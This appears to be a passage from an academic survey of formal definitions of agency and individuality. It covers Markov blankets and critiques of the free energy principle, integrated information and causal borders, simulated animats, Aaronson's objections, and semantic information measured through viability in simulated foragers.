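Bertschinger and colleagues hoped that non-trivial informational closure would capture what it is to model an environment, without anyone needing to find a model inside the system. In *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, Biehl and Kanai (2020) tested the idea on a process that can certainly count as modelling. The process keeps a tally of each outcome in a series of independent random events, such as coin flips. The tally is all that a Bayesian reasoner needs to estimate the coin's bias. Its non-trivial closure equals the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of one observation. For a fair coin, this is zero after one flip, half a bit after two and about 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it grows without limit.

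The measure passes this test, since a process that learns the correct model gets a high score. But the tally's dynamics don't involve beliefs, and a mechanical counter would score just as well. The tally also never becomes closed, because every new flip brings in another bit.

Chang and colleagues also point out that different mechanisms can produce the same score. The alternating system in the table might have an internal clock that happens to be in step with the environment, or it might just copy a sensor, and its sequence of states would be the same either way. Flipping the system's state by hand would distinguish the two, because a clock would stay out of step, while a copier would be back in step at the next reading. Chang and colleagues argue that when observations are noisier than the environment, a system can score higher by modelling the environment than by copying its sensors. A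 high enough score would then be evidence of modelling, although a positive score alone would not.

The same problem affects attempts to measure autonomy, meaning how far a system determines its own future. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) found in *Autonomy* that the right measure depends on the direction of influence between the system and its environment. If the system cannot affect its environment, the measure should discount everything that the environment's history predicts, as A does. If the system fully controls its environment, A would discount what the system itself brought about, so A* is better. When influence runs both ways, the statistics don't determine whether to attribute the outcome to the system or the environment. Knowing the causal structure resolves this, except in cases like XOR, where neither produces the outcome alone.

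### Markov blankets

A more direct approach is to look for the boundary itself. Divide the variables into external states e, internal states i, and two kinds of state between them: sensory states s, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states a, through which the inside influences the outside. The states s and a form a Markov blanket if

p(e, i | s, a) = p(e | s, a) p(i | s, a)

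Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside, or about the outside by looking inside. Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables whose arrows form no cycles. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The standard physical example is a cell membrane.

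A barrier that carries all influence between inside and outside is not necessarily a blanket, because knowing its current state may not make the two sides independent. Suppose that the outdoor temperature fluctuates at random, that the temperature of a wall follows it, that an unheated room follows the wall, and that all three adjust at the same rate. The weather affects the room only through the wall. Yet at moments when the wall is at 10 °C, the outdoor and room temperatures have a correlation of about −0.58. If it is warm outside while the wall is only at 10 °C, the weather has recently turned warmer, and the room still reflects the earlier cold, which the wall's current temperature alone does not reveal.

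### From a blanket to apparent inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston built the most ambitious theory of this kind, the free energy principle. It holds that if something persists behind a Markov blanket, its internal states will appear to infer what is happening outside, and its active states will appear to act on those inferences. If so, something much like perception and action would follow from having a boundary.

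*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) sets out the original 2013 argument in detail. The argument starts with a system that changes under both regular forces and random noise. The system has a steady state, meaning that in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each region of its possible states. These shares define a probability distribution, p.

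1. The noise constantly scatters the system, so for p to stay fixed, the regular forces must push it back. One can therefore rewrite these forces as a push towards more probable states, plus a circulating motion that leaves p unchanged. Since −ln p is a state's "surprise", the push reduces surprise.
2. Because of the blanket, one can write the motion of the internal and active states using only the surprise of s, a and i, with no mention of the external states.
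3. Each internal state i is assigned a probability distribution over external states, q(e|i), to serve as its "belief" about the outside. The free energy is then

   F(s, a, i) = −ln p(s, a, i) + D[ q(e|i) ‖ p(e | s, a, i) ]

   where D measures how far the belief is from the true probabilities and is zero only when they match. The argument asserts that one can choose the beliefs so that the internal and active states move as if to reduce F.
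4. The motion is now written in two ways, once with D and once without. For both to be correct, D must have no effect on the motion, so its slope must be zero.
5. From this the argument concludes that D itself is zero, so that the beliefs match the true probabilities. The internal states then look as if they have solved a problem of Bayesian inference.

Later versions work with averages. Each state of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, and pairing these gives a map from internal to external states. If a given state of a cell's surface most often occurs with a certain level of some chemical inside and a certain level of sugar outside, the chemical stands for the sugar. According to the theory, the most likely internal state changes in a way that reduces free energy.

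### Objections and replies

Biehl and colleagues found errors in most of these steps. Some papers define the blanket by which variables directly influence which, others define it by statistical independence, and neither definition implies the other. Even when both hold, the motion of the internal states can depend on terms that the argument leaves out. They also gave a counterexample to the claim that suitable beliefs always exist. The claim becomes true if the beliefs may depend on the blanket as well as the internal state, but only trivially, because one can then define the beliefs as the true probabilities.

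The final inference also fails, because a slope of zero doesn't make D zero. If a belief were wrong by the same amount everywhere, D would be constant but could still be large.

One attempted repair is to rule out most circulating motion between the groups of states. Biehl and colleagues show that, combined with the barrier between inside and outside, this leaves the four groups in a chain: external, sensory, active, internal. Sensory states then have no direct influence on internal states, and active states have none on external states, so it is hard to see why they should be called sensory and active. Biehl and colleagues do not think these problems refute the general idea. The problems also don't affect the many models that assume from the start that an agent minimises free energy, because those models don't derive agents from physics.

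Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the principle's assumptions hold. They studied the simplest systems that could satisfy them, with linear forces, random noise and weak coupling between the parts. The Markov blanket and the required restrictions on circulating motion occurred together only in a very narrow range of cases. These cases needed a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things, which typically affect their surroundings differently from how their surroundings affect them. Aguilera and colleagues expect the assumptions to hold even less often in more complex systems.

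Aguilera and colleagues also object to the theory's use of averages. The theory describes how internal states move on average over all occasions when the blanket is in a given state, and treats this as a description of how the average state changes over time. But a room whose wall is at 10 °C may be warming one day and cooling the next, depending on the earlier weather. The average over all such days can be correct without describing either day. They compare this to claiming that organisms maximise fitness on average, which would be of little use in predicting what any one animal does next.

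Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agree in their reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, and they credit the criticism with improving the theory. But they argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret how surprise relates to free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum. Friston and colleagues have conjectured that blankets become common in systems with very many variables, each directly connected to only a few others. Living things are more like these systems than like one with four variables, so results on small systems don't settle how common blankets are in biology. The small-system results do show that a visible barrier is not enough to establish a blanket, so researchers have to check for one.

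The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). Scientists use Pearl's blankets as a tool for reasoning with a model, to decide which variables to measure and which to ignore, while Friston's blankets are supposed to be real borders between organisms and their environments. They argue that the mathematics of the tool does not establish the borders, since a different model of the same organism may have a different blanket. A defender can answer that the free energy principle takes its blankets from the system's own dynamics and not from a scientist's diagram, but somebody still has to choose the variables that describe those dynamics, and this choice affects which blankets exist.

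### A trial on unlabelled data

Unsupervised Agent Discovery is a program that searches for blankets in recordings of many variables, without being told which variables belong together. It first discards variables that hardly change. It then groups the rest into a chosen number of clusters, placing variables with high mutual information together, and tests whether each cluster has a blanket. The test asks whether the cluster's internal states and the external states are independent at the next step, given the cluster's current state:

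p(i′, e′ | i, s, a) = p(i′ | i, s, a) p(e′ | i, s, a)

Real boundaries always leak some information, so the program allows a small amount ε of remaining mutual information. If the test fails, the program repeats it with fewer clusters. Once the test succeeds, the program labels each variable in a cluster as sensory, active or internal.

The program's developer tested it on a simulation of simple controllers in a shared environment. When the controllers interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent. The developer considers this reasonable because such controllers are not independent in the way a strict blanket requires. But most agents interact, and two people remain separate agents when they talk to each other. A larger ε would keep more agents separate, but then the number of agents found would depend on how much leakage the user allows.

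The program also counted several separate solar panels as one agent, though few people would call even one panel an agent. It grouped them because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Their high mutual information comes from this common cause, as with two copies of the same coin flip.

The developer lists further limits:

- The program needs a lot of data, and it tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. The developer altered the simulated controllers to avoid this.
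- It needs detailed measurements, including of an agent's insides, which are not available for people. Indirect measurements would make the results less reliable.
- An unmeasured common cause can shift the apparent boundary. This is a particular concern for systems spread over many computers and partly dependent on human operators.
- Agents may change during the recording, or learn something that affects their behaviour only after it ends.
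- The calculations may be statistically unstable, and the number of combinations to check grows very fast with the number of variables. The developer's answer is that people manage to recognise agents in complex data, so it must be possible.

The program does not yet find agents in real-world data. Better algorithms might remove some of its difficulties, but a recent proof shows that they will not remove the problem with copies. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, describes two cellular automata in which every cell holds two bits. In one, nothing ever changes. In the other, the first bit of each cell stays put and the second moves one cell to the right at every step. Both start with the same pattern in the first bits at two separate places, and with all the second bits set to zero. Moving zeros changes nothing, so the two histories are identical. Yet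 if someone alters the second bits of one copy, the change eventually reaches the other copy in the moving automaton but never in the frozen one. Any test that uses only the history, whatever measure of information it uses, must give the same result for both.

Recording only whether an intervention makes a difference is also not enough. Doubrovinski compares a rule that moves a pattern along intact with one that reduces each cell's contents to a single bit as the pattern moves. An intervention has some effect in the same places under both rules, but only the first rule preserves the pattern's details. The test therefore has to measure how much information about the intervention reaches those places.

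Doubrovinski uses this to define an interventional counterpart of a blanket. A region is autonomous if changes made inside it carry forward in full, while changes made just outside it have almost no effect on its later state. A clear example is hard to build. An intervention can destroy a membrane made of ordinary cell states. If the membrane is instead built into the automaton's laws, the region's separation is assumed from the start rather than discovered using the measure. A good example would need a membrane that repairs itself, and Doubrovinski leaves its construction as an open problem.

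### Boundaries in the four cases

Both approaches have trouble excluding the rock. *Biological information* notes that a stone transmits its structure into the future, with the past as sender and time as the channel. A* is very high if the measurements cover many possible rocks, so that a given rock's structure is uncertain. Under the free energy principle, the rock's core "represents" the weather, because each core temperature corresponds to a most likely temperature outside. Nor can the rock be excluded for lacking a real interior, because although a push on its surface moves the whole thing, heat takes hours to reach the middle of a boulder. To distinguish living things, Krakauer and colleagues add a separate requirement that an individual monitor its internal states and correct deviations. This excludes the rock, but it brings back feedback control, which their measures of information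 were not designed to detect.

If the hurricane is like the vortices that Krakauer and colleagues describe, it is an environmentally determined individual. Its border is hard to find because air constantly passes through it and no surface separates it from the surrounding weather. The storm also moves, so a weather station inside it on Tuesday may be outside it on Thursday, and no set of measurements from fixed locations could form its Markov blanket. The analyst would have to find the storm first in order to choose variables that travel with it.

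The bacterium has the most natural boundary, with receptors as sensory states, the motors that turn its flagella as active states, and a membrane around the rest. It still probably fails the strict test, because *E. coli* keeps a chemical record of recent concentrations to tell whether food is increasing, and this record contains information about its surroundings beyond what its receptors are detecting now. As with the wall and the room, the inside and outside remain statistically dependent because of their history. Treating the record as part of the blanket might restore independence, but would leave less of the bacterium inside. The mutant that swims away from food has the same membrane, receptors and motors, so finding the boundary gives no reason to prefer one strain's behaviour to the other's.

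The on/off thermostat described earlier and its room cycle through four states: on at 20 °C, on at 21 °C, off at 22 °C and off at 21 °C. An observer who sees only that the heater is on at a random moment cannot tell whether it will be on at the next step, because it stays on from 20 °C and switches off from 21 °C. The thermostat's A* is therefore zero and its nC is one bit, which makes it entirely dependent on its environment. The combined state of the thermostat and room fully determines their next state, so the pair has an A* of two bits and an nC of zero, and by these measures the pair is the individual. But if the observer records only every second step, the heater alternates between on and off. The thermostat's A* is then one bit and its nC is zero, so it counts as informationally closed without the room.

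## Agents as units of integrated causal structure

An observer who only watches a thermostat may find it wholly dependent on the room or closed off from it, according to how often they take readings. One way to avoid this is to set each part of the mechanism by hand and see what happens to the others. The aim is to find a set of parts that constrain one another as a whole, in ways that would disappear if the set were divided. The edge of such a set is a causal border, and on this view an agent must have its own.

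The most developed method for finding causal borders comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi created as a theory of consciousness. It starts from claims about what every experience is like and derives requirements for the physical system behind the experience. Researchers can use the theory's method without accepting that the method measures consciousness, and several have applied it to agency.

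### The partition test

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, set out a recent version of the method:

1. Choose a set of parts, and hold everything outside it in its present state.
2. Set the parts to each of their possible states, treating all of these as equally likely, and record how probable each next state is.
3. From these probabilities, find the next state s′ that the current state s most strongly determines, and the past state that best accounts for s.
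4. Cut the connections from some parts to others, in one direction or both, and let random noise replace the lost signals. The loss is

   φ = p(s′|s) log₂ [ p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s) ]

A similar formula gives the loss for the past state, and the smaller of the two losses counts as the loss for that cut. The weakest of all possible cuts is the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it severs, and the loss at that cut is the set's integrated information.

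Marshall and colleagues call this quantity φₛ and reserve Φ for a related total. Older studies use Φ for a measure with a different formula but the same logic, and Φ is a convenient name for both measures.

If two variables, A and B, copy each other at every step, the state A = 1, B = 0 is always followed by A = 0, B = 1. If the connection from A to B is cut and a coin flip sets B instead, A still becomes 0, but B becomes 1 only half the time. The probability of the expected next state falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The loss for the past state is also 1 bit, and cutting the connection from B to A gives the same losses. Every cut loses information, so Φ is above zero. Transfer entropy, however, is zero in both directions for this loop.

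Suppose we then permanently remove the connection from B to A, and a separate coin flip sets A's state at each step. A still fully determines B's next state, but a cut from B to A now makes no difference. The expected next state has probability 1/2 with or without the cut, so the ratio is 1 and log₂ 1 = 0. Φ is set by the cut that makes the least difference, so it drops to zero. Φ is likewise zero for any system in which one part influences the rest but is not influenced by it.

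If A and B are both 1 in the intact loop, they stay at 1 forever, yet each cut still removes one bit. Φ depends on what the parts would do in other states, so a system can have a high Φ even if its state never changes.

The partition test also solves a problem with the predictive measures of individuality, which never fall as a system grows. Two unrelated memory bits on opposite sides of the Earth have no connections to cut, so the pair has a Φ of zero. To find a border, the theory picks the candidate set with the highest Φ, discards every set that overlaps it, and repeats the search among the rest. In principle, the search also compares scales of description, from single atoms to whole neurons and from microseconds to minutes.

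Discarding the overlapping sets has odd results. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* notes that if the members of a group communicated so intensely that the group's Φ exceeded their own, the group would become conscious and its members would stop being conscious. The rule is even harder to accept for agency, since a company and its employees can apparently all be agents at once. A theory of agency could instead count every local peak as an agent, meaning any set whose Φ would fall if it gained or lost a part.

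### Tracing an action to its causes

An agent has to be able to act as well as have a border. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest defining an agent as an open physical system that has stable causal borders, which it defines and maintains itself, and that can perform actions that originate inside it.

To test the second condition, they use a method called actual causation, which identifies what brought about a particular event. They look for the earlier state that the event makes more probable, and measure the increase in bits. For example, an AND gate is on only when both of its inputs were on. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely beforehand, finding the gate on raises the probability that both inputs were on from 1/4 to 1, an increase of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Finding it off raises the probability that a given input was off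 from 1/2 to 2/3, an increase of about 0.415 bits. An off gate therefore has a weaker cause, since either input could have been responsible.

Juel and colleagues applied this to simulated agents called animats, which move left or right to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each animat has a network of up to eight on/off units, including sensors, motors and internal units. The networks evolved for 30,000 generations under three conditions: an easy task with two sensors, the same task with one sensor, and a harder task with two. In successful animats with one sensor, internal units supplied a larger share of the causes of movements than in those with two sensors on the easy task. On the harder task, the share was about the same as on the easy one, but the causes of each movement were spread over more units. When the researchers traced the causes of those causes, the chains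 lasted longer inside the animats in these two conditions than in the easy two-sensor condition.

The causes also changed from moment to moment. In one animat, a sensor with direct connections to both motors was not among the causes of one movement but helped to cause a later one. A wiring diagram would not show this. However, "inside" is a matter of degree here, because much of what the internal units hold came through the sensors earlier. The analysis also doesn't take the task into account, so an animat that reliably caught the wrong blocks could score just as well.

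### A larger scale with more Φ

Juel and colleagues took the animat's boundary as given. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, looked for it in an animat that succeeded in 97.7% of trials. Its three internal units all influence one another, while its sensors only send signals and its motors only receive them. Any set that includes a sensor or motor therefore has a Φ of zero, and the boundary runs around the three internal units. On this account, sensors and motors belong to the environment, whereas in the free energy principle they form the boundary.

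Albantakis and colleagues then built the same animat out of 72 simple logic gates. Each internal unit and each motor became a "black box" of 10 to 17 gates, and four steps of the gates corresponded to one step of the animat. They ignored everything in a box except the state of its output gate at every fourth step. Φ was 0.213 for the three internal units, more than six times the 0.032 for the gates inside them.

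The increase in Φ is surprising because a larger-scale description leaves out detail. The researchers tested the same cuts between gates at both scales, so the increase does not come from hiding weak connections inside the units. The weakest cut directly affects only two gates, but at the larger scale it also changes what several units jointly determine about one another. The three units may not be the best description overall. The 43 gates inside them have nearly nine trillion subsets, so the researchers could not rule out a smaller set or an intermediate scale with a higher Φ.

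The larger scale also gave a different account of the animat's actions. To move left, the animat turns one motor on and leaves the other off. At the level of gates, each motor's output had its own cause, with the same strengths of 2 and 0.415 bits as in the AND example, but the combination of the two outputs had no cause of its own. At the larger scale, the combination did have a cause, the joint state of a sensor and two internal units, with a strength of 0.35 bits. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the larger scale explains why the animat moved left.

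Part of this difference comes from how far back the analysis looks. The two motor outputs share inputs four gate-steps earlier, but not one gate-step earlier. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the gates alone are enough to simulate the animat and predict everything it does. Their claim is therefore about which description gives the best causal explanation, and it does not imply that the larger units influence the gates beyond how the gates influence one another.

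### A border that moves

While an animal uses a tool or follows a scent, it is closely coupled to part of its environment in a causal loop. *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* (Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia) proposes that agency consists in changing one's causal border by opening and closing such loops.

The model has three noisy on/off units: a sensor S, a motor M and an environment E. Influence runs in a loop from E to S to M and back to E, and an extra connection lets M affect S directly. When this extra connection is strong, S and M form the most integrated set and barely respond to the environment. When it is weak, the most integrated set is all three units, so no agent is separate from its environment. At a strength of about 1.1, the most integrated set changes from moment to moment with the system's state.

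Aguilera and colleagues measure this switching as

A = ⟨|ΔΦ|⟩ − |⟨ΔΦ⟩|

where ΔΦ is the Φ of the sensor and motor minus the Φ of all three units, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. If ΔΦ is always 0.1, A is zero. If it is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A is 0.1.

They then evolved agents to stay in whichever of two squares was lit, with the light occasionally moving to the other square. At most strengths of coupling to the environment, most of the best agents had an A of zero, but at a strength of around 1, most scored above zero. They speculate that the task is possible but not trivial at that strength, because the agent has to filter noise out of its input. At stronger couplings, the agents performed better, and most simply reacted without any switching.

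A system can therefore do well at a task without agency in this sense. The first model had no goal and still scored above zero, so agency in this sense does not require a task either. It is also not obvious that the agent does the switching, because the environment's state affects which set wins.

### Do larger-scale variables add causal power?

Two recent formalisms give larger-scale variables a more central role. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, describe a loop between scales. A system compresses its many detailed states into a few variables of its own, and those variables then constrain the details. In a bacterium, for instance, the amount of a signalling molecule called CheY-P sums up much of what the receptors have detected, and controls how the flagella turn. Agency also requires the system to generate its own goals. They apply these conditions to several systems:

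| System | Compresses its states? | Do the compressed variables constrain the parts? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stone | No | Not applicable | No |
| Neural network that only compresses data | Yes | No | No |
| Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine | No | Yes | No |
| Deep learning systems such as language models | Yes | Yes | No, because the goal comes from outside |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, minimally |

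Horibe and Suzuki say that their "downward causation" adds no new forces. The larger-scale variables limit what the parts do, as a cell's membrane limits where its molecules go. The loop is therefore a description of how the parts are organised, and it is not always easy to apply. The angle of a governor's arms sums up the positions of many atoms, much as the level of CheY-P sums up many molecules, yet only the bacterium counts as compressing its states. The difference between the bacterium and the language model depends on where their goals came from, and so on their histories as well as their present causal structure.

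Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, want something stronger, and begin by proving that compression alone cannot provide it. Suppose two cells hold the values x₁ and x₂, and each moves a tenth of the way towards their average, X, at every step. The average seems to guide the cells:

x₁′ = x₁ + 0.1(X − x₁)

But X is just (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the same rule is

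x₁′ = 0.95x₁ + 0.05x₂

and X has disappeared. The same substitution works for any larger-scale variable that is a function of the smaller-scale ones. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that such variables have no causal power of their own. By this standard, the animat's three internal units have none either.

To solve this, Ohmura and colleagues add a list of symbols that specifies an equation between larger-scale variables. In their example, the variables are two neural networks, X and Y, treated as mathematical functions, and the lower level consists of the networks' connection strengths and activity. The equation is XY = YX, meaning that the order in which the networks are applied should not affect the result. Feedback adjusts the connection strengths and activity to reduce any deviation from this equation. If the list changes, the feedback adjusts them to fit a different equation. The list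 follows its own law and is not a function of the lower level, so an experimenter could change it while leaving the connection strengths and activity alone. Ohmura and colleagues identify this law with the "I" that initiates an act.

The list has causal power over the networks and isn't a function of them, but the same is true of a thermostat's dial and the temperature of a room. Ohmura and colleagues accept that their system breaks no physical laws, so some physical memory must hold the list. Once a full description of the lower level includes that memory, the list is a function of the lower level, and by their proof it has no independent causal power. The distinction between the part of a system that sets goals and the part that pursues them is still useful.

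### Aaronson's grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued against integrated information theory by describing systems that integrate a great deal of information but do nothing interesting. One such system multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, and CDs and DVDs rely on similar calculations to correct errors. With a suitable matrix, every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, so the system cannot be split in two without severing many of these dependencies. Under the simplified version of Φ that Aaronson used, the system's Φ is half of its total information content, and a large enough system would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. A feedback loop is easy to add, because the output can serve as the next input.

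Tononi accepted this consequence and offered an even simpler example, a flat square grid of XOR gates in which each gate is connected to its neighbours. Cutting a grid of a million gates in half means cutting across about 1,000 rows, whereas a line of a million gates can be cut at a single point. Φ therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates in a grid but stays small in a line. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that this holds even if every gate is at 0. The XOR of zeros is zero, so the grid never changes, like the copying pair when both variables are 1.

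In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson goes through Tononi's defence, which argued that scientists should judge a theory of consciousness by established facts, not by intuitions about grids. For example, the cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, but removing it hardly affects consciousness. The theory can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another. Tononi also argued that seeing a blank wall involves a rich structure of positions and distances, and that a grid's causal relations have the same structure.

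Aaronson replied that any definition has to get the clear cases right. A thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice needs replacing, however good the theory behind it. He argued that if it is an established fact that the cerebellum is not conscious, it should also be an established fact that the grid is not. He added that a rope looks spatially structured too, although a line of gates is not conscious according to integrated information theory.

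The grid is a weaker objection to the theory of causal borders than to the theory of consciousness. It has no sensors or motors and does not maintain its own border, so it does not meet Juel and colleagues' definition of an agent. It still shows that a high Φ is not enough for agency. If an engineer attached wheels to the grid and let some of its gates steer them, its movements would have causes inside an integrated system, but it would have no apparent goal.

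Others object that integrated information theory relies on what would happen in other states. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, imagines cooling part of a brain until it becomes inactive. The theory's result would depend on whether the cooling was reversible, even if nobody ever reversed it. But any account that uses interventions to define borders relies on such counterfactuals, and Doubrovinski's frozen and moving automata show why histories alone are not enough to identify borders.

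### Simulated brains

The same emphasis on mechanism leads to a controversial claim about computers. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) reports that Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch would deny consciousness to a conventional digital computer running a perfect emulation of a human brain. On their view, an electronic device with connections like the brain's could be conscious, because the partition test applies to the physical parts and their connections. In a simulation, two neurons that influence each other may be numbers in memory that the same processor updates in turn, so the hardware lacks the brain's network of mutual influence.

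If agency needs the same kind of border, a robot with such a computer could behave exactly like a person even if its simulated brain were not a causal unit. Functionalists reject this because they hold that a program with the right causal organisation is enough. Behaviour alone also cannot reveal a causal border, since a feed-forward system with a Φ of zero can, for a limited time, reproduce the behaviour of a system with loops.

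### Causal borders in the four cases

Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Its value depends on how one divides the system into parts, which states one distinguishes and how long a time step lasts. Under the theory, one makes the choices that maximise integrated information, but this calculation is not well defined for real matter. Barrett and colleagues think the theory would have to work with continuous fields to fit modern physics.

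Simpler measures exist, but they don't always agree. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compared six of them on simulated networks of eight units, and no two agreed throughout. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) found that measures of integrated information correlated with free energy in simulated agents, and that the correlation grew with the size of the agents' models. This result connects two theories of borders but doesn't show that either identifies agents.

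The verdicts from integrated information on the four test cases are therefore inferences from what is known about each system's structure.

The bacterium is the best candidate. In *E. coli*, receptor activity changes the chemical record of recent concentrations, and that record changes receptor activity. This two-way influence should give the network some integrated information. The flagellar motors mostly receive signals without sending any back, so they would probably fall outside the border, as the animat's motors do. Horibe and Suzuki explicitly call the bacterium a minimal agent. The mutant that swims away from food could have the same internal loop and border, with only its motors' response reversed.

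Aaronson says that a thermostat has a small but nonzero Φ, and Tononi accepts this. However, the loop that matters for control runs through the room, so cutting the connection between thermostat and room in either direction would lose some of the causal structure. The most integrated unit may therefore be the thermostat and room together, which is also the individual according to the predictive measures. Horibe and Suzuki exclude the Watt governor, which suggests that they would not count the thermostat as an agent.

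The method gives no clear answer for the hurricane. Neighbouring parcels of air push on each other both inside the storm and beyond it, so the least disruptive cut need not follow the storm's edge. The hurricane also has no obvious units to start from, which illustrates why Barrett and colleagues want a version of the method for continuous fields.

Horibe and Suzuki deny agency to a rolling stone, and a rock fails Juel and colleagues' definition because it performs no actions of its own. However, a high Φ for a rock is hard to rule out if Tononi's grid can have one while nothing in it changes. The rock's atoms push and pull on their neighbours in a regular lattice, much like the gates in the grid.

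## Loops that keep the system itself in existence

On a family of views from theoretical biology, a causal loop makes a system an agent only if it helps keep that system in existence, because only then can things go well or badly for the system itself. On these views, a bacterium that swims towards food differs in agency from a mutant that swims away from it, because the mutant starves. Theories of control, boundaries and causal structure give no reason to count the first as an agent rather than the second.

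The quantitative version of this view measures how much a system's survival depends on information about its surroundings. In the organisational version, the criterion is whether the system produces the parts that keep it going.

### Information that a system needs

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory of semantic information is the quantitative version. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system X and an environment Y. Choose a period of time, and a probability distribution p(x,y) over their starting states.
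2. Choose a viability function V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, V = −H(X), so viability falls as the system's final state becomes more uncertain.
3. Scramble the information by replacing p(x,y) with p(x)p(y). The system and the environment keep their usual ranges of states, but the two no longer match.
4. Let both versions run to the end of the period and compare them. The difference is the viability value of the information:

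   ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

5. Repeat the test with partial scrambling, which stops the system from distinguishing some states of the environment from others. Find the version that preserves full viability with the least mutual information. The information that remains is the semantic information.

The fifth step separates useful information from the rest. If a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only the bit that gives the location of its food affects its survival, it has one bit of semantic information. This version covers information the system has at the start. For information it acquires later, such as a bacterium's readings of a gradient, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy from the environment to the system.

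Thought experiments illustrate the method. Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many of them crumble within a year, so a rock's information has almost no viability value. Moving hurricanes elsewhere in the summertime Caribbean makes little difference to them after an hour, because the ocean there is also warm and the air above it cool. By contrast, if an experimenter moves birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests, they can't find their stores, and more of them die within the year. Scrambling helps the "anti-chemotactic" mutant, a bacterium that swims away from food, because it would find more by swimming at random. Its information therefore has a negative value.

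The hurricane's low score depends partly on where the swap can send it. A hurricane moved over land or cold water would soon weaken, so including such destinations would give its information a higher value.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also built a numerical model. Food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle, knowing which. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food. Its knowledge amounts to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But if the food is in any of the middle three places, the agent can eat at once, so it gains nothing from telling these three apart. It only needs to distinguish the left end, the middle and the right end, which takes

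0.2 log₂ 5 + 0.6 log₂ (5/3) + 0.2 log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

After five steps, the information has a viability value of 22.1 bits. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, the value is −13.7 bits. The values are large because the model gives the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, on the grounds that there are many more ways to be dead than alive.

Both agents have 1.37 bits of semantic information, because the measure includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. This is awkward for the suggestion that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information, since the two would then be equally agents. Only the value of their information distinguishes them. Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which of their measures would best identify agents.

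### How much a forager has to know

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, turns towards any food within its sensing range R, and eats any food within its reach r. Its viability is its expected lifetime. To scramble its information, they added random errors to the direction it turned, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error.

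Lifetimes hardly changed until the errors passed a threshold, and then they fell sharply. Geometry explains why. A forager that sets off at an angle θ from the true direction misses food at the edge of its range if R sin θ is greater than r. To be sure of reaching the food, it therefore needs

log₂ [π / arcsin(r/R)] bits

each time it detects some. In the main simulations R was four times r, so errors of up to about 14.5 degrees were harmless and the threshold was about 3.6 bits. The threshold was the same at different speeds and for four different ways of searching.

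The forager's need for information also depends on how much food there is. Even a forager that turns in random directions runs into some food, and its expected lifetime is

(s/μ) / (1 − v/v*)

where s is its starting energy, μ is the rate at which it uses energy, v is its speed, and v* is the speed at which it finds energy by chance as fast as it uses it. As v approaches v*, the forager becomes almost immortal without knowing where any food is. Semantic information is therefore partly a measure of scarcity. The same forager, with the same sensor, would have plenty of it in a poor environment and hardly any in a rich one. This is a reasonable result for a measure of what information is worth, but an odd one for a measure of agency.

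The same pattern appears in a simulated bacterium that starves after 20 steps without food. In *Semantic Information in MC*, Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran 20,000 simulations, varying how many nearby food items it could detect from none to the normal nine. A bacterium that could detect only three or four items, depending on the food supply, still had about 90% of the normal survival rate. Survival rose roughly in proportion to the transfer entropy from the environment where food was scarcest, but levelled off where there was more food.

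*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) extends the method to a whole biosphere. In its model, daisies regulate their planet's temperature as its star brightens, and the biosphere needs a minimum amount of information to survive. The method applies to a planet's life as easily as to a single cell, because the analyst chooses what to treat as the system.

### Low entropy and existence

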